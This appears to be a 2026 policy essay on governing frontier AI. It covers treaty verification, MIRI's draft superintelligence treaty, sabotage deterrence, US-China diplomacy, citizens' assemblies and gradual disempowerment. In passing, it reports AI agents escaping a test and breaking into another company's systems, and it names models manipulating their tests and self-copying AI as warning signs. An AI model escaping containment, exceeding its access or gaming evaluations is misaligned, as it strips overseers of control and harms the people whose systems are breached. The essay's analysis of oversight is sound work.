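Whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and spying need no new technology. They can reveal a secret site or a false transcript, but nobody knows how reliably. Suppose each person on an illegal project has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. A project with 200 people would have an 87% chance of exposure that year, and one with 20 people would have an 18% chance. As AI takes over more research, a secret project will need fewer people, so exposure will become less likely. The Soviet Union's hidden biological weapons programme suggests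 that 1% may be too high for a police state.

#### How close the methods are to use

Combining verification methods helps if they fail for different reasons. Three independent methods that each had a 40% chance of catching a violation would together have a 78% chance. If all three failed together, for example because the same secret police could defeat them, the chance would still be 40%. Baker and colleagues think six largely independent layers are possible: features in chips, network taps, power sensors and similar devices, whistleblowers, interviews, and intelligence gathering. They expect that cheats could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

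*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is slightly more hopeful about the near term. It concludes that countries could probably verify many agreements even if they had to do so very soon, although most of the methods it covers need years of research first. Both can be true if governments start with crude measures, such as moving chips into a few sites that both sides can watch, which would take much more political will than installing a sensor.

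### A draft treaty against superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has warned about AI for two decades, has written a complete agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop the development of more dangerous AI, potentially for decades. People could keep using current, safe applications.

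The main limits concern compute:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Later training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed under supervision |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s | Only in a registered, monitored site |

The limit on clusters is so low because a small cluster can do a lot of computation if it runs for long enough. Sixteen H100s would reach 10²² FLOP in about 18 days, but would take five years to reach 10²⁴.

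Members would accept continuous checks at the monitored sites, and would have to power down chips whose use inspectors couldn't verify. This rule is sensible because it puts the burden of poor verification on the chips' owner. Under most agreements, inspectors who can't tell what is happening have to prove a violation or leave.

Better training methods would weaken a fixed limit on compute long before it had been in place for decades, so the agreement also restricts research into better algorithms. That restriction is much harder to check than a limit on chips, which take up space and draw power, because a researcher can come up with an idea at home. Inspectors would have to rely heavily on interviews and informants, and governments would need new powers to police scientific work.

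If a country defied the agreement, members could respond with sabotage, the seizure of chips and ultimately military strikes on data centres. The penalties are drastic because the drafters believe superintelligence could kill everyone. A fine would do little to deter a country that expected to gain control of the world.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under the agreement the United States would give up its lead, people would lose the benefits of better AI, and inspections might expose secrets. They also see some risk of helping authoritarian governments, although less than on the current path. They present the agreement as an eventual goal to be reached in stages, and don't expect states to adopt it soon.

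The draft is most useful for showing how much a lasting halt would require. It also gets harder to carry out the longer countries wait, since preserving current AI meant keeping chatbots and fairly limited agents in November 2025 but could mean keeping systems that already do much of AI research a year later.

### Smaller agreements first

Amodei would start with bans on narrow and obviously dangerous uses rather than a halt. He expects a speed limit on self-improvement to be much harder to agree on. In a modest precedent, Joe Biden, then the US president, and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

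This order makes sense if the aim is to get signatures, because states lose little by giving up things they don't want to do. The order is different if the aim is an agreement that each side can check:

| Agreement | What each side gives up | What inspectors would have to find |
|---|---|---|
| No use of AI to make biological weapons | Little | A few people using a model in a laboratory |
| Waiting period before a new model does AI research | A good deal | What a company uses its own model for |
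| Cap on training compute | A great deal | Large groups of chips |

A cap on training would be the easiest of these to verify, because training above the cap needs the most equipment. A ban on AI-designed weapons would be the easiest to sign, but it could become another treaty that nobody can verify, like the Biological Weapons Convention.

Compliance with a waiting period would be hard for other states to verify. A company could break the wait without building anything, by asking its newest model to write research code on the same chips that the model uses to write code for customers. An evaluator embedded in the company might notice, but China and the United States are each unlikely to let the other's evaluators read their companies' internal messages. A waiting period may therefore work well as a national law but badly as a treaty.

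### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed an alternative that doesn't depend on a treaty. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country seemed close to dominating the world with AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, and could escalate to bombing data centres. The threat of sabotage is meant to deter any country from making the attempt. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the great powers are already in this position.

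Threatening to attack a rival's AI project is appealing because each country needs only its own weapons and spies, and data centres are large, fragile targets. But a threat deters only if the other side believes it. If a government thinks a rival's project has a 20% chance of succeeding, and that an attack has a 50% chance of stopping it, then attacking has only a 10% chance of preventing a defeat. The attack is worth making only if defeat would be more than ten times as bad as the consequences of attacking. When the rival has nuclear weapons, those consequences could include a war that destroys both countries.

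As the project nears success, attacking it becomes easier to justify, but less time remains to do it. The decisive step could also be an algorithm that spies never see, running in a data centre that looks unchanged. A country that fears sabotage also has good reason to move its chips underground or spread them across many sites, which would make them harder to bomb and to inspect.

Nuclear deterrence worked partly because a missile launch was unmistakable. Nobody has defined an equivalent for AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend that countries clarify what would trigger an attack and keep data centres away from cities. They also favour some mutual transparency, so their plan would depend on many of the same inspection methods as a treaty.

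### Where diplomacy stands

AI was a central topic at the UN General Assembly in the week of 21 September. Aguirre (2026) reports in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* that a UN-backed scientific panel said safeguards were "unravelling", and that Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that people must keep control of AI. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing". Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, asked the Security Council for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents.

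Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. His refusal matters more than the 22 signatures because so many of the leading developers are American. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants countries to act anyway by barring companies that can't meet basic safety requirements from their markets. This could influence a company that needs foreign customers, but not a secret government project.

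#### The incident channel

Later that week, Trump hosted Xi in Washington. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). But the two governments set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next meeting due in November, and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to their announcements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

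The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Chinese officials might think the US government was attacking. A prompt call could explain what had happened and help them stop the break-in. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

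However, an incident channel doesn't limit what anyone builds, and a government can use it to lie. The channel would be more useful if governments called each other before the damage occurred. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*, economic officials from the US and China had discussed early warnings of potential threats before the summit, but the announcements refer only to incidents.

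#### China's position

Xi said at the summit that AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity (Naharnet, *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit*, 2026). China's government had already called for AI to remain under human control in its Global AI Governance Initiative, published in October 2023. The initiative also opposes exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI and unilateral measures that disrupt the supply chain, a clear reference to American restrictions on chips. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, which China wanted to host in Shanghai.

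China's official position combines support for human control of AI with a demand for equal access to the technology. The demand is probably the better guide to what China would want from a negotiation, because endorsing human control requires no concessions, and China, like the United States, has not publicly offered to let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

#### Britain's compact

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes both rivals, in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham presented the country as an honest broker for a global agreement, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. On 30 November Burnham gave more details of the proposed "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

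- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves good purposes, such as medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

These are still principles, with no triggers or penalties, though the third provides for someone to measure compliance. The UK's AI Security Institute will publish more detailed standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

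Britain is seeking an international agreement on AI regulation before it passes its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting avoids a national law that other countries might not match, but it also means Britain has no working law to show them as an example. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) says the plan needs both the United States and China to agree. Given Trump's speech in September, agreement on how to test models looks more achievable than agreement on how fast to build them.

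### Export controls and cooperation

In October 2022, the United States stopped selling its most advanced AI chips to China, and it has revised the restrictions several times since. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He thinks the two are compatible because a larger lead gives American companies more time to be careful. In May, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) called it "essential" that the United States and its allies stay ahead of authoritarian governments.

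Chinese officials could reasonably read this as an invitation to accept second place. They have other reasons for suspicion. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, mentions reports that Anthropic had placed engineers in the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations, presumably against China and Iran. It also describes a US Commerce Department order that made the company cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models.

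The type of limit affects who would accept it. Suppose American companies are eight months ahead. If both countries halved their speed, Chinese companies would take 16 months instead of eight to reach today's American level, and would remain behind for as long as the agreement lasted. If both countries instead stopped at the same level of capability, Chinese companies would soon catch up. The United States should therefore prefer a speed limit, and China a ceiling on capability. A deal might combine them, with a speed limit now and a common ceiling later.

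In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) also thinks China will reject any deal that keeps it permanently in second place. He argues that the United States should be prepared to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. Export controls could be a bargaining tool of this kind, but only if the United States is willing to relax them when China complies, which is hard to reconcile with a policy of keeping them in place.

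Verification could make it safer to relax export controls on chips. Shavit suggested that if the United States and China agreed on acceptable uses for restricted chips, and inspectors could confirm how Chinese companies used them, the United States might reverse some of its controls. China would get chips in exchange for admitting inspectors, and American firms would get customers. But a buyer could expel the inspectors and keep the chips, so the seller would want to deliver them gradually.

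Controls that last too long could also destroy the advantage they rely on. Sastry and colleagues warn that restrictions encourage countries to build separate supply chains. If China made enough advanced chips itself, the United States would lose its leverage, and a register based on a few Western and Taiwanese suppliers would miss much of the world's computing power. Selling China more chips might delay its self-sufficiency but would also help its developers catch up.

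*America First* argues that the United States might not need a deal to slow AI progress, because no other country can produce a frontier model. This could be right for a short slowdown. It is less convincing for a long one, because Chinese developers could catch up to today's frontier while American companies waited.

### Whether a pact needs trust

Wagman thinks the two countries only need to agree that some outcomes, such as losing control of AI that can copy itself, would be terrible for both. They don't need to trust each other or agree about censorship, surveillance or military AI. They would choose warning signs in advance, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research or models making more sophisticated attempts to manipulate their tests, rather than negotiate a permanent limit on the pace of AI development. When those signs showed that danger was outpacing safeguards, both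 countries would slow or pause particular kinds of work.

An agreement to slow AI development only once certain warning signs appear has a political advantage, because leaders who doubt the danger can sign without slowing anything down yet. But the warning signs would be hard to agree on. Even METR and Anthropic disagreed about whether Anthropic's models had crossed one such threshold, and two rival governments would have less access to each other's models and stronger reasons to disagree.

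Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and aims to make cheating detectable, with consequences serious enough that states are better off complying. The Financial Action Task Force does something similar in Wagman's field, the fight against money laundering. Its members, which include the United States and China, review one another's laws and publicly list countries that fall short. Banks then treat those countries as riskier. Researchers at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that a listing reduced the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its annual output.

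That penalty is real and doesn't require a world government, but it has mostly fallen on smaller economies. The task force has never put the United States or China on its list. If either broke an AI agreement, the main penalty would be that the other stopped complying. This may be enough if both would rather pace AI development together than race, as in an assurance game. If either would rather cheat while the other complied, the agreement will hold only if that state expects to gain very little by cheating.

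How much a state gains by cheating depends on how quickly its rival notices and reacts. If inspectors take three months to find a violation and the rival takes another month to restart its own work, the cheater gets a four-month head start. Recursive self-improvement would make those four months worth more, so inspections would have to become more frequent as AI got better at research.

Frequent inspections also produce more false alarms. If each monthly inspection has a 2% chance of wrongly suggesting a violation, a country that never cheats has a 38% chance of at least one false accusation within two years. An agreement that collapsed at the first accusation would probably not last long. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union created a standing commission where officials could privately discuss suspicious activity. The AI dialogue that Washington and Beijing set up in September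 could serve the same purpose if they ever reached an agreement.

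## Who sets the principles, and whether they can be changed later

An agreement between Washington and Beijing would let two governments set the pace of AI for about eight billion people, most of whom can't vote in either country. "Human control" of AI always means control by particular people. A rule can be clear and enforceable but still illegitimate, meaning that people who dislike it have no good reason to accept it.

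### Four sources of authority

Companies know the most about their models and can act fastest, but nobody elected their leaders. Altman recently said the world should "accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that the public had no say in that trade-off. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises a similar problem with Amodei. Even if Amodei's concern is genuine, he runs the company that is winning the race, and it was promoting a potential $30 trillion market while he called for a slower pace.

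OpenAI's leaders accept part of this criticism. In 2023 they wrote that the limits and goals of the most powerful AI should be decided democratically, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* says the company doesn't want power concentrated among a few companies, governments or individuals. But OpenAI still writes its own principles and decides when to change them.

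Elected governments have a better claim to set the principles, and they can enforce their decisions. But voters choose a president for many reasons besides AI, and foreigners who would share the consequences have no vote. International bodies include more countries, but their members are governments, many of them unelected. Citizens' assemblies, whose members are ordinary people chosen by lot, can represent the public more directly.

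| Who decides | Whom they answer to | Power to enforce | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Mostly shareholders | Only over their own models | They profit from speed |
| National governments | Voters, in democracies | Strong at home | Foreigners have no say |
| International bodies | Member governments | Depends on powerful states | Those states can refuse |
| Citizens' assemblies | Nobody directly | None of their own | Governments and companies can ignore them |

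### What polls show

Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compares five national polls from 2026:

| Poll | Month | Too fast, or should slow down or stop | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | January | 59% | 64% | 54% |
| CBS News/YouGov | September | 55% | 68% | 41% |
| Quinnipiac | September | 77% | Not published | Not published |
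| AP-NORC | September | 64% | 76% | 54% |
| The Economist/YouGov | October | 71% | 82% | 59% |

The CBS and Quinnipiac polls were taken about a week apart, but their results differ by 22 percentage points. Quinnipiac asked whether companies should stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated", while CBS asked about speed without giving a reason. The pollsters also used different samples, but the wording probably explains much of the gap. Many people seem to want a temporary slowdown for safety reasons.

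None of the five questions mentioned a drawback of delay, such as China catching up or new medicines arriving later. The polls are therefore good evidence that Americans are uneasy about the pace, but not of how long a delay they would accept. They also show a gap between public opinion and policy. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, quotes Trump as saying in China that the United States opposes "anything to control" the technology.

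### The case for a citizens' assembly

Members of a citizens' assembly hear evidence, question experts, discuss the issue and make recommendations. DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* counts more than 1,000 assemblies and similar panels worldwide. DemocracyNext, which promotes them, says growing evidence suggests that they reduce polarisation and produce well-reasoned recommendations.

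Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, wants an assembly to set the pace of frontier AI. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, describe a race among American companies inside a larger race between the United States and China. Fear of China is the main argument against binding rules at home, so ending the global race would also remove the companies' best excuse for avoiding them.

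Landemore and Tang think both races are stag hunts, in which each side would slow down if it trusted the others to do so. The sides lack that assurance, which requires verification and a witness they all find credible. Evaluators can't reassure a rival government if the labs engage them and define the risk thresholds they use. Landemore and Tang propose an assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of labs and governments.

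An assembly seems better suited to choosing a limit than to confirming that everyone is keeping it. If an assembly chose the limit, neither Washington nor Beijing would have to accept a number set by the other. But its members would be ordinary citizens, who can't tell whether a training run is hidden in a data centre. They would have to rely on inspectors, and a government that distrusted the inspectors would have little reason to trust the assembly. Even reliable assurance wouldn't be enough if either race is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side would still gain by breaking the limit while the other kept it.

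The membership would also be contentious. If organisers drew 100 people in proportion to world population, about 18 would come from India, 17 from China and only 4 from the United States, where most of the leading developers are. The US government would be unlikely to accept that, and the Chinese members might not feel free to disagree with their government.

#### Expertise, speed and power

Xiyue (2026) argues in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* that assemblies are poorly suited to working out why an AI system failed, because this takes specialised knowledge and giving members the technical details could spread dangerous information. Emergencies also need a faster response than an assembly can provide. An assembly could instead set limits on emergency responses in advance and later review whether officials acted legitimately. Under this division, an assembly might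 decide how much risk is acceptable, while experts estimate the risk of a particular model.

Speed is a problem even without an emergency. France's Citizens' Convention on Climate took 150 people about nine months, long enough for a company to release several generations of models. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, published in August, offers a plan in three tiers:

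1. AI models consult hundreds of millions of people and produce a draft constitution for AI within months.
2. People from around the world discuss and revise the draft online, with AI facilitators.
3. Local and national assemblies, ideally with referendums, feed into a global assembly that can ratify, amend or replace it.

If AI advances quickly, the world at least has the first draft. But the draft would depend on the companies whose power it was meant to limit, because they own the models and have the users. Landemore concedes that those users may not represent humanity. The models may also distort what people tell them. The Economist compared 25 models with survey respondents in 88 countries and found that the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average person's.

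An assembly's power depends on what happens to its recommendations. In Ireland, 99 randomly chosen citizens recommended allowing abortion, and in the referendum that followed, 66% of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban. In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to put forward the climate convention's proposals "without filter", but the government weakened or dropped many of them. The convention's members later rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average.

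Landemore expects a global constitution for AI to work like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, rather than through enforcement in court. Campaigners cite the declaration, and governments that violate it damage their reputations. Countries that refused to take part in the AI constitution might also lose access to joint safety research or favourable deals on chips. That could influence a small country, but the United States and China control much of the research and chips that other countries would withhold.

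### What companies have asked the public

Landemore describes several earlier exercises as proof that consulting the public on a large scale is possible:

- In 2022 Meta brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries in small online groups to discuss harassment in virtual reality.
- In 2023 and 2024 it held two forums on generative AI, each with more than 1,000 people. In the first, most participants thought chatbots should be able to use past conversations as long as users knew about it.
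- In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project collected principles for a model from about 1,000 Americans. Roughly half of the public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's own, and a model trained on them gave less biased answers in some areas.
- Also in 2023, OpenAI chose 10 teams from nearly 1,000 applicants to design ways for the public to influence how AI behaves.
- In 2025 an AI interviewer asked nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for. The interviews took one week.

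The Anthropic experiment is the most informative because the company trained a model on the answers and measured the difference this made. The 2025 interviews reached far more people, but they were a survey of customers, who didn't discuss anything with one another.

These exercises mostly concerned the behaviour of products. None covered whether companies should build more capable AI, or how fast, and the companies decided what to do with the results. A small internal team at Anthropic wrote the new constitution for Claude that the company published in January 2026, with help from the model and a few outside experts.

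*The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* objects to using democratic tools to give AI legitimacy without real accountability. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) sets out milestones for judging how democratic an organisation's decisions are, which could help outsiders tell whether it is transferring power or only consulting people.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and democratic publics* criticises the focus on temporary assemblies and recommends studying lasting democratic publics instead. This is a serious objection for AI, because an assembly disbands after making its recommendations, while parties, unions and campaign groups can keep watching a company for years. An assembly would probably achieve the most if such groups took up its conclusions and legislators had promised in advance to vote on them.

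### Permanence and revision

Someone will later want to change the principles, whoever writes them. Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise to pause when keeping it became too burdensome, which shows how little protection an easily amended rule gives. But early rules for a new technology also contain mistakes, as Collingridge warned, and those mistakes stay in place if nobody can change the rules.

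Permanent rules can also preserve one group's values. The philosopher William MacAskill discusses this danger in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) as value lock-in, where one set of values shapes the future and nobody can realistically replace it. Past regimes couldn't lock in their values for long, partly because rulers died, officials disobeyed and rivals invaded. AI could weaken all three limits. A ruler could copy an AI system's goals exactly from one generation to the next, use the system to police the population without fear of refusal, and rely on it for defence. If slave owners had possessed such technology, slavery might never have ended.

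Landemore points out that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected the exclusion instead of discarding the constitutions. This is a good argument for starting with an imperfect text, provided the people it leaves out can still change it.

#### Ways to make rules hard, but not impossible, to change

Under a supermajority rule, a change needs a set share of votes well above half, such as two-thirds. Suppose a nine-member board can loosen a limit on AI, and commercial pressure gives each member an independent 50% chance of voting to do so. With a simple majority, the board loosens the limit half the time. If it needs seven votes, the chance falls to 9%. But suppose the limit is a mistake, and each member has a 70% chance of recognising this. The seven-vote rule then reduces the chance of correcting it from 90% to 46%. The board could require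 seven votes to loosen a limit and only five to tighten it, although a tighter limit may not be safer if it blocks defensive uses of AI.

An expiry date forces legislators to reconsider a rule, but it also helps those who want the rule to end. The US ban on many semi-automatic weapons ended in 2004, ten years after it began, because Congress did not renew it. A temporary limit on AI could also lapse just when models became most dangerous.

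Scheduled reviews let people reconsider a rule while it stays in force. Under the Montreal Protocol, experts reassess the science at least every four years. Members can then vote by a two-thirds majority to adjust limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the decision binds even those who voted against it. Four years would be far too long for AI, so a regulator would need to review its limits every few months and after any serious incident.

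OpenAI's evolving limits would loosen only when developers had shown that their safeguards were good enough. This puts the burden of proof on the companies that gain from going faster. But a temporary limit becomes permanent if the standard is impossible to meet, and companies will meet the standard too easily if they judge their own evidence.

These methods can work together. Legislators could require a supermajority to repeal the duty to keep AI systems stoppable, while an agency reviewed the compute thresholds every few months.

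### Power in the hands of enforcers

Rules that bind every developer need a powerful enforcer. An agency that can inspect any data centre and stop any training run could also favour a friendly company or punish a critic. The danger is greatest if a government restricts companies but exempts its own projects, because it would then have the only unrestricted AI in the country. The EU's AI Act already excludes systems that are solely for military, defence or national security purposes.

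Weak enforcement doesn't avoid concentrated power either, since the company that wins the race may end up with it. It seems better to enforce the rules while limiting what the enforcer can do. An agency that can only stop a project is less dangerous than one that runs the project itself. Legislators can also have separate bodies set limits, inspect companies and punish violations, and let courts review their decisions. These protections still depend on officials obeying the courts and on voters being able to remove a government.

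### Gradual disempowerment

Suppose people choose good principles, every developer obeys them, and the public keeps the legal right to change them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could still lose control without any AI system rebelling or escaping. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
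2. People influence them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also because these systems need human labour and thought.
3. If AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward things that are bad for people, AI may pursue them more effectively.
5. A loss of influence in one system spreads to the others. For example, companies can use economic power to change the law.
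6. Eventually people may be unable to command resources or affect what happens to them, perhaps even to survive.

People can buy coffee because growers and shops want their money, and most people have money because someone needs their work. In the United States, about 60% of economic output goes to workers, a share that has stayed fairly stable for over a century. If AI did most of the work, much of that income would go elsewhere by default, and businesses would have less reason to make what ordinary people want.

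Governments also rely on citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that this encouraged states to provide schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police who will follow orders. A government with AI workers to tax and AI police to protect it could ignore protests more safely. Countries that live on oil revenue are a partial comparison because their rulers depend less on taxpayers. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar comparison in *The Intelligence Curse*. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* summarises their work and proposes citizens' assemblies as a remedy.

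Development principles might not prevent any of this. Each company that replaces a manager with a well-tested AI system obeys the rules, and each system does what its owner asks. A company that keeps people in charge may lose business to one that doesn't. The early signs could even look good. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise while AI automates some tasks, then collapse before it can do every task.

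Government is not an easy solution either. If the state taxed AI companies and supported everyone who had lost a job, people would have an income, but the government paying it would no longer depend on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden". People might keep the right to amend AI's rules but lose the means to make anyone comply.

#### Replies and untested premises

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this account and a related one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh for assuming that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose influence. That assumption is questionable because AI development needs investors, customers, electricity and political stability. Mass unemployment could disrupt all of them and give people time to respond. But a disruption that slowed AI might also do a lot of damage, and companies could resume development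 once it had passed.

People might also notice the danger and stop it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies will use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, which makes resistance harder. That is plausible, but resistance could still succeed, especially if trustworthy AI systems help voters understand what is happening and bargain for their interests. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest developing such AI delegates.

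Ownership could also protect people. Someone with no job can still have influence as a shareholder, and a public fund could give everyone a stake. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's counterexample that England's landed aristocrats lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting with most of the wealth. However, the aristocrats mostly lost power without becoming destitute, so the example is better evidence for a relative decline than for the worst outcome.

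The comparison with oil states is mixed evidence too. Norway found large oil reserves in 1969 and remained a democracy, probably because it already had strong institutions. Pensioners also keep much political power without working, although they have working relatives and paid taxes earlier in life. These cases suggest that votes and laws can protect people whose labour a state doesn't need. But Norway still needs human officials, police and workers, so it can't show what would happen if a state needed almost nobody.

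The main premises remain untested. No country has replaced most human labour, so nobody knows how much of democracy's strength comes from elections and how much from the state's need for people. Nobody knows whether helpful AI would preserve people's influence, whether losses in one system would spread faster than other systems could correct them, or whether the result would be irreversible. The argument gives a coherent reason to worry about lasting control, but no basis for a precise probability.

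Some of these premises will become easier to check as AI spreads. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of economic output separately from labour and capital, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how hard laws are for people to understand. They regard limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps, because the more a limit costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it. Legislators could still attach duties to these measurements, for example by requiring human approval of more decisions once AI makes a certain share of them, but they would have to do so while they still depended on voters.
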